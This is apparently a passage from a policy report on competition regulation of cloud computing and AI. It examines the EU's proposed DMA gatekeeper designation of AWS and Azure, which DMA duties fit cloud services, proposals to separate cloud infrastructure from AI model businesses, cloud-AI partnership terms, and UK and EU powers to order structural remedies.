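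Article 3(8) of the DMA allows the Commission to designate a company below the thresholds as a gatekeeper if it can establish that the company has a significant impact on the EU market, that its service is an important gateway through which businesses reach end users, and that its position is entrenched and durable. The Commission can consider the company's size, the cost of switching, economies of scale and how many layers of the business the company owns.

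The gateway condition is the hardest to meet. An app store stands between a developer and the people who download its app, and can block the developer from reaching them. A cloud provider rents machines to the developer, who deals with its customers directly. ICLE's *Clouded Judgment*, a brief critical of the Commission, argues that the case for designation confuses gatekeeping with size. It adds that these would be the first designations to rest entirely on the qualitative criteria.

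Zoboli sets out two ways around the problem. The Commission could rely on the marketplaces run by the large clouds, where the provider does stand between independent software companies and the cloud customers who buy from them. Or it could argue that a company that owns the infrastructure, the software tools and the applications has at least as much power over businesses as an app store does. The marketplace argument fits the law better, but it barely covers rented computing, the core of the business. The broader argument matches the economic concern but is more open to challenge in court.

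On 25 June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft its preliminary view that it should designate AWS and Azure under the EU's gatekeeper rules. It described them as the largest and second largest cloud services in the EU (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It said their investment and capacity seemed to have significantly outpaced competitors', and their users appeared to face lock-in and high switching costs.

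The Commission also went further than the UK inquiry on AI, finding that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". AI was greatly increasing demand for cloud services, and AWS and Azure appeared to keep a large part of the new demand within their own ecosystems. For example, a customer that comes to Azure for an AI model may then store its data and run its other software there.

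A year earlier, the CMA had found that few customers chose a cloud for its AI. It looked at 2024 and early 2025, and the market may have changed since. But the Commission published no figures with its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the new demand AWS and Azure keep, or whether Google keeps as much.

The Commission had not announced a final decision by 6 December 2026. Stan reported on 2 October that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission had a draft decision and planned to adopt it in November, though the timing could slip. On 6 December, Pritchard wrote that two unnamed sources had told Reuters the designations were coming, but that the Commission had not confirmed them. If the Commission designates the two services, Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply, until about mid-2027.

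### Which DMA duties fit the cloud

Foo reported for Reuters in June that designation would bring duties including limits on self-preferencing and requirements for interoperability and data portability. Several of these duties are narrower than they sound, because legislators wrote them for particular consumer services.

| Duty | Does it reach cloud services? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tying | Partly | A gatekeeper cannot make customers sign up to another of its large core platform services, or make businesses use its login or payment service in their own products |
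| Use of customers' data | Yes | A gatekeeper cannot use a business customer's non-public data to compete with it, and needs consent to combine people's personal data across services |
| Portability | Yes | Customers get free and continuous access to their data |
| Switching | Mostly no | Users can switch between applications that they reach through the gatekeeper's service |
| Ending a contract | Yes | Termination terms cannot be disproportionate |
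| Interoperability | No | Operating systems, virtual assistants and messaging |
| Fair terms of access | No | App stores, search engines and social networks |
| Self-preferencing in rankings | No | Search results, online marketplaces and similar listings |

The missing interoperability duty matters most. Ofcom had seen evidence that AWS and Microsoft sometimes gave rivals' services access to infrastructure functions late or not at all. Designation alone would not give the Commission a specific rule against this. Zoboli also finds that neither the DMA nor the Data Act specifically addresses software licensing, the subject of the UK case against Microsoft. The DMA's ban on tying does not help, because Windows Server and SQL Server are not designated services, and Microsoft allows customers to use them on rival clouds but charges more for it.

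Two of the duties could still be useful. If a start-up ran a chatbot on AWS and sold it to businesses, Amazon could not use non-public data from the start-up's use of AWS to improve a competing product. That would protect an AI developer against the company that owns the layer below it, though a regulator would find a breach hard to detect from outside.

The portability duty might also go further than the Data Act. If "free" access covers the regular transfer of data to a second cloud, AWS and Azure could no longer charge even enough to cover their costs, and the customer sending 20 terabytes a month would pay nothing. Nobody has tested that reading. Zoboli thinks that the DMA's portability rules, which legislators drafted with consumer services in mind, do not address the cloud's particular competition problems.

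### The third investigation and AI models

The third investigation could fill some of these gaps. The DMA gives the Commission 18 months for such an inquiry, so a report is due around May 2027. The Commission could then propose new duties to the European Parliament and the member states, but adopting them would probably take years. It could adjust existing duties more quickly through a delegated act.

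Under Article 12 of the DMA, the Commission can use a delegated act to extend a duty from one kind of core platform service to another, so it could make cloud computing subject to the rule on fair terms of access. It can also extend a rule about dealings between several core platform services to dealings between one such service and the gatekeeper's other products, which could stop a company from making its cloud customers take its business software or its AI model. But a delegated act has to start from an existing duty, and a full standard for interoperability between clouds would probably need new legislation.

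AI models are not on the DMA's list of core platform services, but virtual assistants and search engines are, so an AI product that works as one of these could fall under the DMA. If AWS or Azure sells access to a model as part of its cloud, the Commission might treat that access as part of the designated service. A developer that sells its model directly to customers would not be covered.

The Commission cited the companies' AI partnerships as a reason to designate them as gatekeepers, but none of the current duties regulates the terms of a partnership, such as how much computing power a developer must buy from its investor. The Data Act does not regulate these terms either, because it deals with customers who want to leave their cloud provider.

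### The companies' objections

According to Stan, AWS argued in June that the Data Act already covers the cloud and that companies might invest less in Europe if the EU added more rules. Microsoft had described the European cloud sector as innovative when the Commission began its investigations. Neither designation case covers Google, which TechSpot counts among the "big three" of cloud computing. The Commission's finding that AWS and Azure are the two largest services in the EU partly explains why. But if customers now choose a cloud based on its AI, it is harder to justify leaving out Google, which has its own leading models.

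AWS has a good point about switching, because the Data Act covers notice periods, transfer charges and data formats in far more detail than the DMA does, and its ban on switching charges had not yet taken effect when the Commission reached its preliminary view. Zoboli reports on a private meeting about these questions, held in April 2026 by IE University's Center for the Governance of Change. Two of the 19 participants were from Microsoft. Some participants wanted to see what the Data Act achieved before any designation, and one compared early designation to "building the house from the roof". Others replied that the longer regulators wait, the harder it becomes to free locked-in customers.

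The Data Act applies the same rules to AWS as to a small French provider, so it is badly suited to conduct that is harmful only when a large company does it. If AWS favoured its own database on its own cloud, for example, it could shut out rivals across Europe, while a small provider doing the same would do little damage. Customers' protection may also vary by country because national authorities enforce the Data Act, whereas the Commission enforces the DMA for the whole EU.

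The claim that gatekeeper duties would deter investment is hard to judge without knowing what the new duties would be. The present DMA duties would require fairly little of AWS and Azure, which weakens both that claim and the claim that designation would change the market.

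## The case for separation and the points in dispute

Advocates of separation think that rules on switching and fair treatment leave the main problem in place, because a cloud company that also sells AI models still earns more when customers choose its own models. They would remove the incentive to favour those models by giving the cloud and the models different owners.

Narechania and Sitaraman make this argument in detail in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They want the law to treat cloud computing like electricity, a basic product that anyone can buy for any use. One of their precedents is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped US railways from carrying goods, with one exception, from companies in which they had a stake. Without this rule, a railway that owned a coal mine could give rival mines worse service.

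Suppose AWS is short of AI chips, and both a start-up and Amazon's own model team want them. An equal-treatment rule would require AWS to share the chips fairly, but Amazon would still gain if the start-up's training ran late, and AWS could blame a technical fault. A separately owned AWS would gain nothing from the delay.

Narechania and Sitaraman accept that rules against discrimination could help, but consider them second best to separation. To enforce such rules, a regulator has to audit the company or wait for complaints, and businesses may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. A regulator can much more easily check whether a company owns a business that the law forbids it to own. They also expect separated cloud companies to put more effort into improving the cloud itself. Their concerns go beyond prices to the political influence of a few very rich companies and what happens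 to everyone else if one of them fails.

### Where the line would fall

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) contains sample legislation for the US Congress that would separate IaaS and PaaS from AI models, AI applications and the online software that depends on IaaS and PaaS. The separated companies could not share staff or directors, and the law would apply to cloud providers of every size.

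The proposal would reach well beyond AI, since Microsoft would have to separate Azure from its online Office products as well as from its models. Meta, which builds data centres for its own use, could carry on as before because the proposal excludes private clouds. Google could apparently sell its cloud business and keep enough computers to continue training its Gemini models. The proposal would protect AI developers from a supplier that competes with them, but it would not stop the richest technology companies from owning both computers and models.

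The idea now has some support in Congress. In October 2026 Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, published a framework for a National AI Charter Act. It would require every AI company to hold a federal charter and would separate AI companies from "Big Tech monopolies", according to Swenson (2026), in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*. On 1 December Jayapal said that AWS would have to sell either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, according to Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*. The framework is a long way from becoming law, but if enacted it would change the companies that serve British and European customers without any decision by the CMA or the Commission.

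### What separation could cost

A company that designs chips, runs data centres and trains models can adjust each to suit the others. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that it may be worth keeping chips and cloud together, in which case they would separate those two layers from the ones above. That would still put chip designers and model builders in different companies. Separate companies can cooperate by contract, as Amazon and Anthropic have on Amazon's AI chips, so separation would lose only the gains that contracts cannot reproduce, and nobody has a good measure of those gains.

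Cloud companies have also paid for a great deal of AI development. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion in OpenAI by early 2025, when OpenAI's latest annual revenue was about $3.5 billion. A ban on such stakes would have blocked that investment. The CMA accepts that such partnerships can increase innovation, and two members of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have stressed AI's potential to increase growth and productivity (Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). But OpenAI has since found other backers, including the Japanese investor SoftBank.

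Ramzanali argues that shareholders need not lose, because they would exchange one asset for another, and an independent cloud company could win customers who now avoid buying from a competitor. This is a fair answer to worries about share prices, but it does not address the disruption to customers. AWS advertises 356 products and Azure more than 300, and an agency would have to decide which side of the split each category belonged on. A database with a built-in AI assistant would be hard to classify.

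Opponents can also point out that the biggest clouds have not produced the most popular models. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft sell their own models, but neither was among the leaders. If they have used their clouds to push those models, they have had limited success so far. Google is an exception because it has both a large cloud and leading models, though its cloud is the smallest of the three.

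CERRE thinks "sustainable and intense competition" in AI is possible and would intervene only at particular chokepoints, such as access to certain datasets. Advocates of separation reply that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have bought shares in the leading developers, so they profit even when their own models lose.

### Switching costs or ownership

Conduct rules work best when the expense of leaving is what keeps customers with a cloud company. They work less well when the company has power over an AI developer because it funds the developer, owns part of it and controls computing power that the developer cannot easily get elsewhere.

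The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers three partnerships. Public reports put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion. FTC staff used the agency's legal powers to obtain contracts and internal documents. They found that the developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on the investor's cloud, and got discounted computing in return.

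Some investors also had the right to share in the developer's revenue, the right to be consulted on certain decisions or exclusive rights to some products. Staff found that the investors could see sensitive information, such as how a model performed and how much customers used it, and might use that information to build competing products. Staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law, and their documents went only up to September 2024.

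These contracts also create switching costs. A developer that has promised to spend billions on one cloud cannot easily move the work elsewhere, and it may have to adapt software written for the investor's chips. A ban on egress fees does almost nothing to reduce these switching costs.

UK merger rules recognise three levels of power over another company: material influence, control in practice and full legal control. The CMA decided in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. Microsoft had no right to appoint directors. Its influence came from its investment, supply of computing and rights to OpenAI's technology.

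The CMA relied particularly on OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft for computing when it found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Microsoft had been OpenAI's only supplier of computing until January 2025, when the companies replaced exclusivity for most new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business first. The CMA also said that its decision was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns. It had found no change of control that it could review, and it was too late to review the influence that Microsoft had acquired in 2019.

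The terms have loosened since then. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In April 2026 the two companies announced that OpenAI could sell its products on any cloud. Anthropic added a third cloud investor in November 2025, when Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure. Microsoft also began offering Anthropic's Claude models, which AWS and Google already sold.

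Both sides can use this history. Funding still comes with large purchase commitments, and Anthropic's promised spending on Azure was six times Microsoft's maximum investment. But the two developers gained more freedom without any regulator ordering a separation, probably because every large cloud wanted their models. The case for separation may be strongest for new developers without a popular model, who have much less bargaining power. The FTC studied only OpenAI and Anthropic, so its evidence does not show how cloud companies treat such developers.

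### Can a regulator detect unequal treatment?

Gail Slater, a former head of antitrust at the US Department of Justice, has said that a dominant cloud provider could use prices, bundles, technical links between products and "preferential access to compute" to help its own AI business (quoted in Bologa, *AI Antitrust*, 2026). A regulator can find prices and bundles in contracts, but access to computing is harder to judge. If a rival waits six weeks for chips, the cause may be discrimination, a shortage or a request for an unusual configuration.

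Ramzanali and Rajan give an example from the next layer up. Anthropic cut off the coding start-up Windsurf's access to its models after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Anthropic executives said openly that they did not want to help a competitor. The cut-off was obvious, but a slightly slower service would have been much harder to detect. Separating cloud from models would not remove this conflict, because Anthropic owned the model and competed with Windsurf in applications. Ramzanali and Rajan therefore want a law against unreasonable discrimination by model developers, as do Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*.

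Britain has tried to police a similar conflict in telecoms. BT owned the local lines that many of its rivals needed to reach their customers. To avoid a full market investigation, BT gave Ofcom legally binding undertakings in 2005, and in January 2006 it put the lines into a separate unit called Openreach. Under this functional separation, Openreach had its own management but remained part of BT. For many products, Openreach had to supply rivals on the same terms and timescales, and through the same systems, as BT's own retail business. Ofcom could then compare, for example, how long each company's customers waited for a line.

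Ofcom decided in 2016 that this was not enough, because BT could still favour its retail business when deciding where and how to invest in the network, and such favouritism would not show up in figures on waiting times. In March 2017 BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company, still owned by BT but with its own board and staff. That month Ofcom also fined BT £42 million because Openreach had wrongly reduced the compensation it paid rivals for delivering high-speed business lines late.

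This experience supports advocates of separation on one important point. A regulator can check whether two customers get the same product on time but will struggle to tell whether the owner planned the network to suit itself. A cloud company makes similar choices when it decides what chips to buy and whose models to design its data centres for.

The comparison with Openreach also has weaknesses. Openreach sold fairly standard products, often at prices that Ofcom controlled, whereas a large AI developer negotiates for thousands of linked chips and may be the only customer placing such an order. A regulator would have fewer similar deals to compare, so functional separation would probably work less well in the cloud. But many of BT's rivals had no other network to use, while a developer that AWS treats badly can try Azure, Google or a smaller specialist. Discrimination by one cloud company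 should therefore do less damage, at least when its competitors have spare chips. Openreach also provides no evidence of what a change of ownership would achieve, because Ofcom did not require one.

### Separate ownership with the same contract

OpenAI and Anthropic are already separate companies from their cloud suppliers. Separation would force the suppliers to sell their shares in the two companies, but it would not automatically end the contracts between them.

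Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in an AI developer, which promises to spend $3 billion of it on the investor's cloud over five years. A new law then requires the cloud company to sell its shares to a pension fund. The cloud company no longer profits when the developer beats its rivals, and it loses any information rights that came with the shares. But the developer must still spend the $3 billion on the company's cloud, and the developer's software still runs best on the company's chips.

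Narechania and Sitaraman note that a separated platform can still choose its customers and charge some of them more, and they would add equal-access rules where it has market power. Ramzanali would also ban committed-spend discounts, egress fees and preferential treatment when supply is short. That goes further than the CMA, whose inquiry group cleared the discounts in their current form. The advocates of separation therefore want conduct rules as well. Long purchase commitments do have a legitimate use, because they give a cloud company some assurance that a customer will pay for a data centre built to serve that customer.

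Separating cloud from models would also not address power over chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, for $12.93 billion. Bologa reports that the US Department of Justice is asking whether the deal could tie those developers to Nvidia's chips.

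### Existing powers to order separation

The UK already has the power to break up companies after a market investigation. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA must find that a feature of a market harms competition, and its remedy must be reasonable and practicable. Its predecessor used this power in 2009 to make the airport owner BAA sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its two main Scottish airports. BAA fought the decision in court and did not complete the last sale until 2013. The cloud inquiry was also a market investigation, so the inquiry group had the same power until it closed the case in July 2025. The CMA would now have to start a new investigation to use that power.

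The CMA could also order a sale through a pro-competition intervention under the SMS regime. It must first designate the company, then investigate for up to nine months and find harm to competition connected with the designated activity. The order must be proportionate. The proposed designation of Microsoft covers business software, so an intervention might address how Microsoft uses that software against rival clouds, but it could not apply to AWS. If the CMA opened a cloud case in spring 2027, it probably could not order AWS to sell anything before autumn 2028.

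Merger control can stop a cloud company from buying influence over a developer, but only when the deal gives the company enough influence to fall under the merger rules. According to the law firm Weil, Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral did not give Microsoft even material influence.

In the EU, Article 18 of the DMA allows structural remedies against a gatekeeper that breaks the rules systematically. The Commission must have issued at least three non-compliance decisions against the gatekeeper within eight years, and must find that it has kept, strengthened or extended its gatekeeper position. The remedy must be proportionate and necessary to make the company comply. Breaches in Amazon's or Microsoft's other designated services would count towards the three. But the DMA has no duty to share AI chips fairly and no rule on the terms of AI partnerships, so conduct in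 those areas would count as a breach only if it broke an existing duty.

The Commission can also order structural changes under ordinary competition law after it proves an infringement. It must show that no equally effective conduct remedy exists, or that any such remedy would burden the company more. American experience suggests that proving an infringement may not be enough to bring about a breakup. Hendrix (2026) reports in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* that two US federal judges found that Google had illegal monopolies, one in search and one in advertising technology, but neither judge broke up the company.

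### Which tools reach which harms

The separation column assumes a law like Ramzanali's that also makes cloud companies sell their stakes in AI developers. The EU column includes the DMA duties that would apply if the Commission designated AWS and Azure.

| Harm | UK tools | EU tools | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Voluntary changes now; binding rules need an SMS designation in cloud | Data Act gives switching rights, but helps less with using several clouds | Little effect, because customers would still have to rebuild their systems to leave |
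| Microsoft's licensing terms | A conduct requirement, if the CMA designates Microsoft | No specific rule | Helps only if Azure and the server software have different owners |
| Favouring one's own models | The Microsoft case could protect rivals to Copilot; rules on access to computing need an SMS designation in cloud | DMA limits some tying, but has no rule on access to chips | Removes the motive, though the cloud could still favour large customers |
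| Misuse of rivals' data | A conduct requirement, after an SMS designation in cloud | DMA bans the use of business customers' non-public data to compete with them | Removes most of the motive; a ban on shared staff helps keep data apart |
| Dependence on a funder | Merger control, if the deal gives enough influence; otherwise a new market investigation or an SMS designation in cloud | No specific rule in the Data Act or DMA | Ends the shareholding but leaves purchase commitments unless the law also limits them |
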